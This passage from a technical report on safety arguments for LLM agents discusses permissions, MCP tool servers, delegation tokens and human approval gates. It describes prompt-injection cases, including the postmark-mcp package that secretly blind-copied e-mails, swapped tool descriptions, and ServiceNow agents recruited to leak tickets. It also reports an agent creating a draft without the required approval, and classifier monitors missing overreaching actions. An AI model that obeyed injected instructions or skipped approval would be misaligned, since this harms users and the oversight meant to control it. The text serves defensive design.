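Another system, *RTBAS*, uses a model to judge which earlier data a tool call depends on, so that fewer tasks fail. Shah and Kathrotia report that it stopped all the targeted attacks in AgentDojo with a small loss of usefulness. Because a model makes that judgement, a permission argument can count RTBAS only as an extra precaution. They also describe *FLOWSEAL*, which checks confidentiality at the tools, using records of where data came from.

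All these designs fail if a label gets lost. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of agents that merge old memories to save space. In 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model, merging kept a claim but lost the restrictions on its use. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. Keeping enough records can be laborious. In one system for analysing shared data, the designers had to record 75% to 90% of the data's history to block the leaks they had measured.

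## Can an outside tool server be a component in the argument?

The design that keeps customers' details apart relies on the shop's tools behaving as described, whatever the model writes. The shop can check this if it writes the tools itself. But developers often connect agents to tools from other organisations. The shop might use a payment company's server for refunds and an e-mail company's server for replies, and its safety argument would then depend on programs whose code it may never have read.

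### How an agent uses a tool server

A *tool server* is a program that offers tools to agents, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. In July 2026, the MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The harness first requests a list of the server's tools. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry includes a name, a plain-language description, and a *schema* that defines the arguments the tool accepts. The harness puts the list into the model's input. When the model requests a tool, the harness passes the tool's name and arguments to the server, which carries out the action and returns the result.

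A remote server runs on a machine the shop doesn't control. For a refund, the harness can record the description the model received, the amount it requested and the server's reply. Shah and Kathrotia recommend also storing a *hash* of each schema, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. But none of these records shows what happened on the payment company's machine. The server could refund the wrong amount, or pass the customer's details to another company, and still return "refund issued".

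Other servers are packages that the agent's owner downloads and runs. The owner can then read the code and watch its network connections. But an outsider's program then runs on the owner's machine, and Surapani and colleagues cite research showing that MCP servers frequently have broad access to their host machine.

The specification also allows a server to offer different tools depending on the credential it receives. The shop should examine the tool list using the agent's own credential, since an engineer's credential might produce a different list.

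### Read-only and destructive labels

A server can attach labels, which MCP calls *annotations*, to each tool. Four of them describe how the tool behaves:

| Label | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True |

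Harnesses mostly use these labels to decide when to ask a person to confirm. The specification states that "clients **MUST** consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers." Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the documentation for one of the official software kits, adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on labels from untrusted servers.

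The project discussed this problem in a March 2026 blog post. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, had asked during the original review how a client could use a label it couldn't trust (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The designers compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. The project acknowledges that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway, and it recommends network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data.

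A label can't serve as evidence about the server because the server's author can set it to anything. To see this, compare how likely the read-only label is in two cases:

P(label | the tool is read-only) / P(label | the tool secretly deletes files)

The label supports the claim only if this ratio is above 1. An author who wanted to hide the deletion would presumably always add the label, so the denominator is close to 1 and the ratio can't be much higher than 1. It may well be below 1, because many honest developers leave labels out. If the shop knows that the author is honest and careful, the label is some evidence for the claim, but the safety argument then depends mainly on what the shop knows about the author.

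The defaults treat every tool as the worst case, so any label that changes a default makes the harness less careful, for example by letting it skip a confirmation or retry a call. A harness could ignore all labels from unknown servers without reducing protection, though it would be somewhat less convenient to use.

### How a server can break the argument

*A tool's description can steer the model.* *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of servers on the public internet, points out that agents treat tool descriptions as trusted context when preparing a call. Instructions in a description can therefore work like instructions hidden in a customer's e-mail. Limits enforced outside the model still hold, but even if the agent stopped reading strangers' e-mail, the shop couldn't assume that nobody could steer it.

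*The tool can change after somebody approves it.* In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that a trusted server can often gain new abilities or access to more data without being approved again. It describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that already had a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server supplied a harmless description at installation, then replaced it after the second use, and the agent exposed the user's messages. The MCP specification recommends, but doesn't require, that servers send a notification when their tool list changes. That notification doesn't cover new code behind an unchanged description.

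*The server can do more than its description covers.* The postmark-mcp package, described below, did this.

*An honest server can have ordinary security holes.* The NSA reports that some MCP software can run an attacker's input as code, and that many implementations have no authentication. If the payment server didn't check who was calling it, an attacker could bypass the shop's harness and request refunds. Before version 0.14.1, MCP-Inspector, a program for testing servers, had a flaw that let attackers run code remotely.

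### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark sends e-mail for businesses. On 15 September 2025, a developer using the name "phanpak" published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. The package let agents send e-mail through a Postmark account. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not previously published its own server on npm. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the developer had copied Postmark's code from GitHub.

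The postmark-mcp package worked normally up to version 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line that sent a blind copy of outgoing e-mails to an outside address. Koi says the tool had become part of developers' daily routine before the malicious release, but Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* gives dates for the clean versions that span only about two days.

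Snyk, another security company, published the code of version 1.0.18, which shows why an agent's owner would have had trouble noticing. The schema had no field for a blind copy, so the copy never appeared in the model's request. The result confirmed that the e-mail had been sent and gave the message ID, the intended recipient and the subject, but not the extra address. Checking the version number the server reported wouldn't have helped either, because version 1.0.18 reported 1.0.0. The code also suggests that reports of the package copying *every* e-mail are slightly overstated, since its separate tool for sending templates did not contain the extra line.

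The package had disappeared from npm by 25 September. Koi says the developer deleted it after Koi contacted him. A public database of malicious software listed it the next day (OSV, *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). Deleting the package from npm didn't protect existing users, because their installed copies kept running.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the stolen e-mails. Koi, which sells protection against this kind of attack, estimated 3,000 to 15,000 a day. It reported 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and assumed that each of the resulting 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 e-mails a day. The Hacker News gives 1,643 downloads in total. Automated systems account for some downloads of any public package, and one user can download it several times, so the true number of victims may be much smaller.

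If the shop had used this package for replies, the harness would have sent each reply to the right customer, but a stranger would also have received a copy. The graph of information routes would not have shown this leak if the shop had drawn it from the tool's schema.

Snyk advised users to block the attacker's domain at the edge of their network. That would have done little to stop the copies, because the package gave the extra address to Postmark, whose own servers delivered the mail. A rule allowing the package to contact only Postmark would have failed for the same reason.

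### Surveys of public servers

Several large surveys give a rough idea of how common unsafe servers are. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran automated scanners on 1,899 open-source servers. The scanners flagged ordinary security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them and malicious or suspicious tool descriptions in 5.5%.

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 8,401 valid projects (8,060 servers and 341 clients) from six marketplaces. It classified more than half as low-value or abandoned and found that many projects depended on the same components. Abandoned servers are risky because nobody is likely to fix newly discovered security holes in them. The supply of tools has also grown quickly. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share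 that take actions.

The shop can't learn much from these figures about the particular servers it uses. A scanner searches code for known patterns, and it may not flag a blind copy, because sending one is a normal feature of e-mail software. It also needs the code, which the operator of a remote server may not publish. Testing live servers, as *Exposed by Design* does, can reveal problems such as a missing login, but a tester who only sends requests can't observe what the server does with the data afterwards.

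### Software of unknown provenance

Makers of medical devices have long had to include software that they didn't write. The international standard IEC 62304 calls it *software of unknown provenance*, or SOUP. The term covers generally available software, such as an operating system, that wasn't developed for a medical device, and software without adequate development records.

IEC 62304 allows manufacturers to use software of unknown provenance (SOUP) under conditions that depend on how much harm the software could cause. A manufacturer may have to specify what the device needs from the software, record its exact version, review published lists of its known faults, and plan how to handle updates. When classifying the risk, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail and consider whether something outside it would prevent the harm. For the most dangerous software, the manufacturer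 must also identify any separation between parts needed to control the risk.

This is close to the reasoning in a permission argument. It would work fairly well for a server package that the shop downloads and runs, but less well for a remote server, because the operator can replace the program at any time without telling anyone. The standard also mainly covers accidental faults. A list of known faults wouldn't have included the extra line in postmark-mcp before Koi found it.

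### A contract for the payment server

*Assume-guarantee* reasoning is more useful for a remote server. Computer scientists developed it around the early 1980s to prove things about programs that run at the same time. Each component has a contract, in which *A* is what the component assumes about its surroundings and *G* is what it guarantees in return. The component satisfies the contract if

*A* ⇒ *G*

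which means that *G* holds whenever *A* does. If the shop can show that its own system always satisfies *A*, and has good evidence that the server satisfies the contract, it can rely on *G* without knowing how the server works.

The assumptions mustn't include anything about the model's good behaviour, such as "the agent requests only refunds that customers are owed". Ordinary software can enforce all three assumptions in this contract for the refund agent's payment server:

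1. Only the refund harness holds the credential.
2. Every request identifies a payment, gives a positive whole number of pence, and carries a request number.
3. The harness reuses a request number only when it retries the same refund.

In return, the server makes five guarantees:

| Guarantee | How the shop can test it | What limits the harm if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Money returns only to the card that paid | Refund a test purchase and check the card statement | The refund account holds at most £5,000 |
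| Refunds never exceed the price, even when requests arrive together | Request a penny too much, then send two full refunds at once | The same account |
| Each request number pays out at most once | Send one request twice | The same account |
| The credential allows refunds and nothing else | Try to make other kinds of payment with it | The same account, if it funds every payment the credential can make |
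| Customer data goes only to the bank and the card network | The shop can't test this from outside | The harness sends no names, addresses or messages |

The request numbers are necessary because, as the NSA points out, MCP itself does not ensure that repeating a call is harmless. MCP has a label for tools that are safe to repeat, but it is only a hint.

The tests provide some evidence for the guarantees, though a dishonest operator might behave well only when it recognised a test. An outside audit of the payment company could cover what the shop can't test. A legal agreement could give the shop compensation if a guarantee failed, but it wouldn't show that the guarantee holds.

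The contract also shows which parts of the shop's claim depend on the server. If a person tops up the refund account once a day, the shop can't lose more than £5,000 a day through that account, even if all five guarantees are false. But the claim that refunds go only to the card that paid depends on the payment company, and the safety case should state this.

### What each remedy supports

*Pinning* means installing one exact version of a package, identified by its hash, and refusing automatic updates. It supports the claim that the code in use is the code somebody analysed. A user who had pinned version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would have avoided the attack, but someone who installed and pinned the package on 18 September would have kept the malicious line. Waiting before installing new versions also helps. A two-week delay would have been enough here, because public warnings appeared about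 eight days after the malicious release, but it would also hold back security fixes. With a remote server, the shop can pin only the tool definitions it receives, so it would notice a changed description but not changed code.

A valid signature is evidence that the holder of a particular key published a package and that nobody has altered it since. A valid signature on version 1.0.16 would have shown only that "phanpak" had published it. Signing could have exposed the impersonation if users had required a signature made with Postmark's key.

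*Registries* list the servers an organisation has approved. The NSA recommends choosing maintained projects, reviewing their code as strictly as the organisation's process allows, and enrolling them in a registry for internal use. If the harness refuses every other server, the registry supports the claim that the agent can reach only approved ones. Whether those servers are safe depends on the review. The registry also needs to identify servers by more than their names, because MCP doesn't require names to be unique. The NSA reports that attackers have exploited confusion between similarly named tools to get their own code loaded.

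*Gateways* filter calls between the agent and the server, so they support the claim that forbidden requests never reach the server. Since the July release, remote calls carry the tool's name in a message header, so a gateway can check it without reading the message body. A gateway has to read the body to limit a refund's amount, unless the server's schema marks the amount for copying into a header. A gateway would have allowed the calls to postmark-mcp because each was a legitimate request to e-mail a customer.

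*Running the server inside the shop's own limits* supports the claim that a bad server can do only limited harm. Of these remedies, it depends least on the server's author. The NSA recommends running servers locally when possible. To contain postmark-mcp, the shop could have run it in a sandbox and kept the Postmark credential in a separate intermediary. The intermediary would forward a message only if its sole recipient was the customer on the order, so it would have rejected the blind copy. A gateway in front of the package would have missed the blind copy, because the package added the extra address after receiving the call. The shop can't put such a check behind a remote server, so there it has to rely on limiting the data it sends and what its credential allows.

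The shop may not need an outside tool server to send replies. Sending an e-mail through Postmark's official interface takes only a few lines of code, which the shop could write and review itself.

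## Does a limit survive when the agent hands work to other agents?

Suppose the shop's refund agent now sends each claim it accepts to a payments agent, which calls the refund tool. The shop has analysed what the refund agent can do, but it now needs to know whether the same limits hold for the payments agent and any agent the payments agent calls.

Let *P*₀ be the set of actions that the first agent's permissions allow, *P*₁ the set for the agent it calls, and so on down the chain. The shop wants

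*P*ₙ ⊆ … ⊆ *P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁ ⊆ *P*₀

Each agent can then do at most what its caller could do, so a limit on the first agent's permissions also limits all the others. Security engineers call this narrowing *attenuation*. Progent applies the same condition to automatic policy changes, but compares two versions of one agent's policy instead of two agents' permissions.

### Why permissions widen by default

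The payments agent will often run under its own account. If it also serves the shop's wholesale department, whose refunds can reach £2,000, that account has to allow refunds of that size. A refund agent limited to £200 per refund may then be able to get £2,000 paid out by asking the payments agent, which gives it more authority without changing its permissions. Giving each agent an account with minimal permissions is good advice for an agent that works alone, but it doesn't close this gap, because the payments agent needs the higher limit for wholesale refunds.

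Surapani and colleagues call this *authority drift*. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a hidden request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks. All three control which tools an agent gets, but by default none checks the values in each call. A sub-agent given a refund tool in such a framework can therefore request any amount unless somebody adds a check.

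### The ServiceNow case

Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, demonstrated this kind of widening in Now Assist, an AI product from the business software company ServiceNow. He set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One could read and summarise support tickets, and the other could also create and change records. Costello used an account that could file tickets but not read other people's to file a ticket containing hidden instructions. When the administrator had the first agent process that ticket, it recruited the second agent, which copied a restricted ticket's contents into Costello's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

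By default, Now Assist puts agents that share a channel into one team and lets them discover each other. According to The Hacker News (2025), ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended and has since updated its documentation to describe the risks more clearly. Costello also described the behaviour as expected under the default settings. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks, but ServiceNow's reply supports AppOmni's account of how the agents behave.

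Both agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the conversation. Anyone who compared only their accounts would have found that *P*₁ ⊆ *P*₀, because the accounts were the same. But the permissions widened because the second agent had tools that the first lacked. The comparison therefore has to cover what each agent can do with its tools and account together. AppOmni recommends separate teams for agents with different duties, so that an agent reading strangers' text can't pass work to one that changes records.

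### Tokens that anyone can narrow

The shop could instead give the payments agent no refund permission of its own and have it use only the permission sent with each request. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a suitable credential, called a macaroon. Its holder can add restrictions without contacting the service that issued it, but can't remove any.

The method uses an *HMAC*, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. The payment system starts with a secret key *K* and an identifier for the macaroon, and computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier). Each new restriction then uses the previous code as its key:

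*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, restriction *i*)

For the cracked kettle, the chain might look like this:

| *i* | Who adds it | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment system | operation = refund |
| 2 | Payment system | amount ≤ £200 |
| 3 | Refund agent's harness | order = 4471 |
| 4 | Refund agent's harness | amount ≤ £30 |
| 5 | Refund agent's harness | time < 14:10 |

The payment system gives the harness the first two restrictions and the code *s*₂. The harness adds the other three and sends the payments agent the full list with only the last code, *s*₅. When the payments agent requests a refund, the payment system recomputes the codes from *K*. If the last one matches *s*₅, the payment system checks the request against all five restrictions.

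Suppose an attacker has taken over the payments agent and wants £200. To drop the £30 restriction, the attacker would need *s*₃, which the payments agent never received. The attacker can add a new restriction, "amount ≤ £200", but this achieves nothing because the £30 restriction still applies. If *C*ᵢ is the set of requests that satisfy restriction *i*, the macaroon allows

*C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ *C*₃ ∩ *C*₄ ∩ *C*₅

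and adding another set to an intersection can never make it larger. The guarantee depends on the cryptography and on the payment system's checking code, but not on any model.

A restriction can also require proof from another service. For returned goods, the harness could require the payments agent to get a fresh confirmation from the warehouse's scanning system before the payment system pays.

Macaroons prevent a holder from widening a permission but don't require the holder to narrow it before passing it on. The refund agent's harness could pass on the £200 macaroon unchanged and still satisfy *P*₁ ⊆ *P*₀. If the model set the restrictions, an injected instruction could cause it to set none, so ordinary code in the harness should add them.

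A macaroon also works for anyone who holds it, and Birgisson and colleagues note that a program can gain authority by collecting them. The payments agent might hold macaroons for fifty orders, some from the wholesale department. The order restriction stops it from using a wholesale macaroon on order 4471, which is the kind of mistake Hardy's compiler made. A short expiry time limits how many usable macaroons the agent can collect. The shop must also keep the harness's original macaroon where no sub-agent can read it.

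The payment system still has to keep its running total of refunds, because if an agent copied a macaroon to ten sub-agents, each would get the full amount of any budget written into it.

Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because checking requires *K*. If an outside company handles the payments, either that company has to support macaroons or the shop has to run its own program that checks them before passing requests on. Madden (2024) listed the lack of a formal standard among the reasons not to use macaroons.

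### Token exchange

Many companies already use OAuth, the standard that lets one program use an account at another service without the user's password. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends OAuth to chains of programs through a process called token exchange. A program that has received a token sends it to an authorization server, which returns a new token for the next service in the chain.

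The new token can support *impersonation*, in which the next service can't distinguish the program from the user, or *delegation*, in which the token identifies both. A delegation token can also list earlier programs in the chain. Here is a simplified version for a refund that a staff member called Priya started:

```
on behalf of:   Priya
permission:     issue refunds
acting now:     payments agent
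acted before:   refund agent
```

This is useful for investigating a bad refund, but the standard doesn't allow a service to consider earlier programs when deciding whether to grant access. The payment system can't refuse a £2,000 refund on the grounds that the request came through the refund agent, so the £200 limit has to be in the new token's permissions.

Jones and colleagues suggest restricting what the new token covers, but they don't require the new token to cover less than the old one. In one of their examples, the new token has the same permissions as the old one and expires about 50 minutes later. Cancelling the old token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one.

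An organization can still get attenuation from token exchange if its authorization server compares the requested token with the original and refuses any request that would add permissions or extend the token's lifetime. Its safety case then has to cite that rule and the attempts to break it, because conforming to RFC 8693 is not enough to show attenuation.

The record of earlier programs may also have a weakness. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, one person's analysis sent to a standards mailing list, argues that someone with two genuine tokens could combine their records into a chain that never happened, because the steps are not signed separately. If the analysis is right, the flaw would mainly harm audits, at least where services follow the rule about ignoring earlier programs.

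### The drafts of 2026

Several people have proposed extensions for agents. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check the record of a chain, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent agents that act for people across organisations. A third proposal, AAuth, covers authorization for agents more generally.

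All three are Internet-Drafts that individuals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. The IETF (2026) allows people to cite such drafts only as work in progress, and each draft expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. The versions above expire between November 2026 and January 2027, so anyone writing a safety case shouldn't treat them as established standards.

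Even a fully verified record shows only who passed the work to whom, so the shop would still need the subset check to show that the permissions shrank along the way. Surapani and colleagues describe research proposals that combine the record and the check in one token, but they regard the agreement among these proposals as an intuition shared by a few early papers, not a settled consensus.

### What Agent2Agent leaves open

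The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for communication between agents that different vendors may have built. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it standardises the task, the messages about the task, whatever the task produces, and a card describing an agent and how to log in to it. The calling agent can't see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan, so it can't work out *P*₁ or check that *P*₁ is a subset of its own permissions.

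*Enterprise Implementation of A2A* leaves each receiving agent's server to decide which requests to authorize. If that agent needs another credential during a task, the caller has to obtain it outside the protocol. Version 1.0.0 of the protocol lets an agent pause and request authorization, and the request passes back along the chain of agents until it reaches someone who can decide. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that the specification explicitly leaves undefined what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts, and how to revoke it. AGNTCY promotes its own identity system as part of the solution. The A2A Project's experimental *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* lets the receiving agent request signed credentials during a task.

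A communication protocol can reasonably leave these questions to each organisation, since a bank and a florist need different rules. But this means that using A2A provides no evidence of attenuation.

### When an agent's instruction looks like the user's

Permissions can narrow correctly when one agent hands work to another, while information about the task gets lost. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem in a coding agent that can start sub-agents. Auto mode replaces many permission prompts with a classifier, a model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and judges whether the user authorised each action. Inside a sub-agent, the message in the user's place comes from the agent that started it, so everything that agent requested looks as though the user authorised it.

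Anthropic runs the classifier on each handover, while the task the agent chose can still be told apart from the user's request, and the classifier can block the handover. It also checks the sub-agent's actions as they happen. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its whole history, in case injected text took it over partway through. If this review finds a problem, the classifier adds a warning to the results but doesn't discard them, and it is too late to prevent any harmful action that the earlier checks missed.

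In Anthropic's tests on individual actions, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as covered by the user's consent. That is worrying for handovers, where evidence of consent is often second-hand. Anthropic published no separate figures for the handover checks. Because a model performs these checks, they are only extra precautions.

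The payments agent has the same difficulty when it is told to refund £30 on order 4471 because the kettle arrived cracked. It can't tell whether a staff member confirmed the damage or a stranger claimed it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the harness record the task, the sources of its inputs and the permissions passed on at every handover. Ordinary code can then check that the sub-agent's permissions are a subset of its caller's. In their implementation, the handover step took about 15 millionths of a second, so speed is no reason to leave it out. The subset check doesn't show whether anybody wanted the refund, but the shop can use the recorded sources to treat a customer's claim differently from an employee's confirmation.

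Shah and Kathrotia cite work showing that when agents retry or delegate, each attempt may get a fresh single-use token, so an action approved once can happen several times. The system that issues the tokens can prevent this by counting how often each *approval* has been used. For the shop, one approval number could then lead to only one payment, however many agents handle it.

### Two agents with separate rights

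Attenuation controls only the rights that one agent passes to another. If the refund agent starts two sub-agents with permissions *P*₁ and *P*₂, and they have no other source of permissions, then

*P*₁ ∪ *P*₂ ⊆ *P*₀

The refund agent's sub-agents together have no permission that it lacked, but their combined permissions may still be dangerous. If one can read order records, the other can send e-mail, and the two can exchange messages, they can leak a customer's address just as a single agent with both tools could. Splitting the work helps only if something outside the models restricts what the two can send each other. The graph of information routes needs a separate arrow for each channel between agents.

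When the agents get their permissions from different sources, even the limit on their combined permissions disappears. Suppose a shop has a warehouse agent mark orders as returned, a job the scanner used to do. A customer persuades the warehouse agent that a parcel has arrived, and the refund agent then pays for goods that never came back. Neither agent has passed a permission to the other, so every token check succeeds. The shop has to give the job back to the scanner or analyse the two agents as one system.

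### What a safety case can claim

Within its own business, the shop could defend a fairly strong claim: whatever any of the models writes, no chain of agents starting with the refund agent can obtain a refund of more than £200, or one for a different order from the one in the request. It would have to establish four things:

- The payment system pays only when a request carries a valid macaroon. Testers can try requests with no macaroon, an expired one and one with a restriction deleted.
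- No agent in the chain can reach another way to pay. The shop's inventory of credentials has to cover every sub-agent.
- Ordinary code restricts each macaroon to the right order before passing it on.
- No other agent or employee will make the payment just because an agent asks. A wholesale agent that used its own macaroon to pay a retail customer would be a defeater.

Verifying the macaroon's restrictions is easier than verifying that no agent can bypass them, and someone has to check for other routes again whenever the shop adds an agent.

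When the other agent belongs to another organisation, the shop can make the same kind of claim only about its own systems. Suppose the refund agent contacts a courier's agent about a missing parcel and gives it a macaroon that lets it read the delivery address for order 4471 until six o'clock. The shop's server checks the macaroon, so the shop can claim that the courier's agent can't use the macaroon to read any other order. The claim holds even if the courier's agent is badly designed or under an attacker's control, but it doesn't cover what the courier does with the address afterwards.

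The shop can say much less about what the courier's agent does with the courier's own permissions. If that agent can redirect any parcel on the shop's account, an attacker who steers the refund agent might get a £900 camera sent to a new address by having the refund agent ask for it. Attenuation doesn't prevent this, because it restricts only the permissions that the refund agent passes on, and permission to redirect parcels isn't one of them. Surapani and colleagues list related open questions between organisations, including whose statements about an agent to trust, how quickly partners learn that a permission has been withdrawn, and who is liable when a chain of agents causes harm.

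The shop could replace the refund agent's free-text messages to the courier with a fixed form that allows only parcel location requests. It could also ask the courier to block redirections on the shop's account, then test the block by trying to redirect a parcel of its own. The safety case would have to list the assumption that the courier will keep its promise to leave the block in place.

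## Does a human approval gate count as a limit?

Instead of relying on the courier's promise, the shop could hold each message its refund agent writes to the courier until an employee reads it and clicks "approve". This is an *approval gate*, a point where an action waits until a person allows it. The shop might add another gate for refunds above £50.

If ordinary software enforces the gate, no refund above £50 goes out without a click. The safety case needs a different claim, that nobody clicks when the refund is a bad one. For any gated action *a*:

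- the gate guarantees that if *a* happens, somebody approved it;
- the safety case needs it to be true that if *a* is dangerous, nobody approves it.

Software can enforce the first of these, but the second depends on what people do. The central claim of a permission argument has to hold whatever the staff do, and an employee might approve anything, so a gate doesn't rule out any harm. The agent loses its permission to refund a £900 camera directly but keeps the authority to do it, because it can ask an employee who will approve it.

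A human approval gate limits how fast an agent can take actions that need approval, whatever the approvers decide. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that people spent a median of 16.3 seconds on an ordinary approval prompt. At that pace, one employee could approve about 220 requests an hour, however many the agent made.

### Gates that don't always ask

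An approval gate sometimes doesn't even guarantee that a person clicked to approve an action. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it still created an e-mail draft without asking. They concluded that a model sometimes makes the decision itself under that setting, without telling the user. They could not set any permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail there without asking, although the ordinary chat mode would have asked first.

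These are failures of complete mediation, and a tester can look for them by requesting each gated action and checking that a prompt appears. The tester should also try changing the request after the employee approves it. Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the system then executes. To prevent this, the shop's harness should store the exact order, amount and recipient that the employee saw, and block the payment if any of them has changed.

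### Anthropic's study of Claude Code users

The best-known evidence on how people use approval gates comes from Claude Code. Until August 2026, it normally asked the user before running most commands. Anthropic then made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. In auto mode, a classifier replaces most of the approval prompts. Anthropic published its reasons for the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

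Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. The 97% doesn't establish that many people click without reading, although Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and someone who never reads them approves 100%. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design.

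To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment, knowing that somebody was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts are enough to reconstruct how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

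| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%, well below their average refusal rate. The commands that fooled the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too, so if the shop had a person review the commands its classifier allowed, it couldn't multiply the two miss rates as though they were independent.

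Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of that drop may be because people who click quickly see more prompts and so are more likely to reach 50.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% catch rate to everyone. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and an engineer looking after a live database may read more carefully. Some testers may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic also designed the comparison and sells the product whose new default the study supports. In its earlier test on 52 real cases, the classifier missed 17%, compared with 11% of the planted commands. Even so, the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many planted commands to match the classifier. An organization that assumes its own staff catch nearly everything now needs evidence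 for that.

Anthropic's data from real use is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, a model graded the sessions, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

### Users who switch the gate off

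Many users had stopped seeing the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an *allow rule*, which lets matching shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Allowing Python effectively lets the agent do anything the user's account can do. The share of users with allow rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

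In addition, 62% had at some point used *bypass mode*, which turns off all the prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. These figures don't depend on how testers behaved in an experiment, and they matter at least as much to a safety case. If the case relies on a gate that the user can turn off, it needs evidence that the gate is still on.

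*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. Most of the users who switched off the prompts knew the risk, but they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

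An organisation can take the choice away from its users. Anthropic lets administrators fix the default mode for everyone, and the shop's refund gate can be built into the payment system, where the employee who approves refunds can't change it. But if the prompts are still a nuisance, employees will probably find another way to get through them quickly.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

People who approve an agent's commands face a problem similar to one psychologists have studied in airport security and cancer screening. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, even though the images were no harder. Psychologists call this increase in misses when targets are rare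 the *prevalence effect*.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that even trained radiologists and airport security officers show this effect. In similar experiments with e-mail, people had to pick out malicious messages that made up 20%, 5% or 1% of their mail, and *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* concludes that the attacker has the advantage when attacks are infrequent.

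People seem to miss rare targets for several reasons at once. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people become less willing to say one is present, decide faster that nothing is there, and look at fewer objects before deciding. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attribute most misses to drifting attention.

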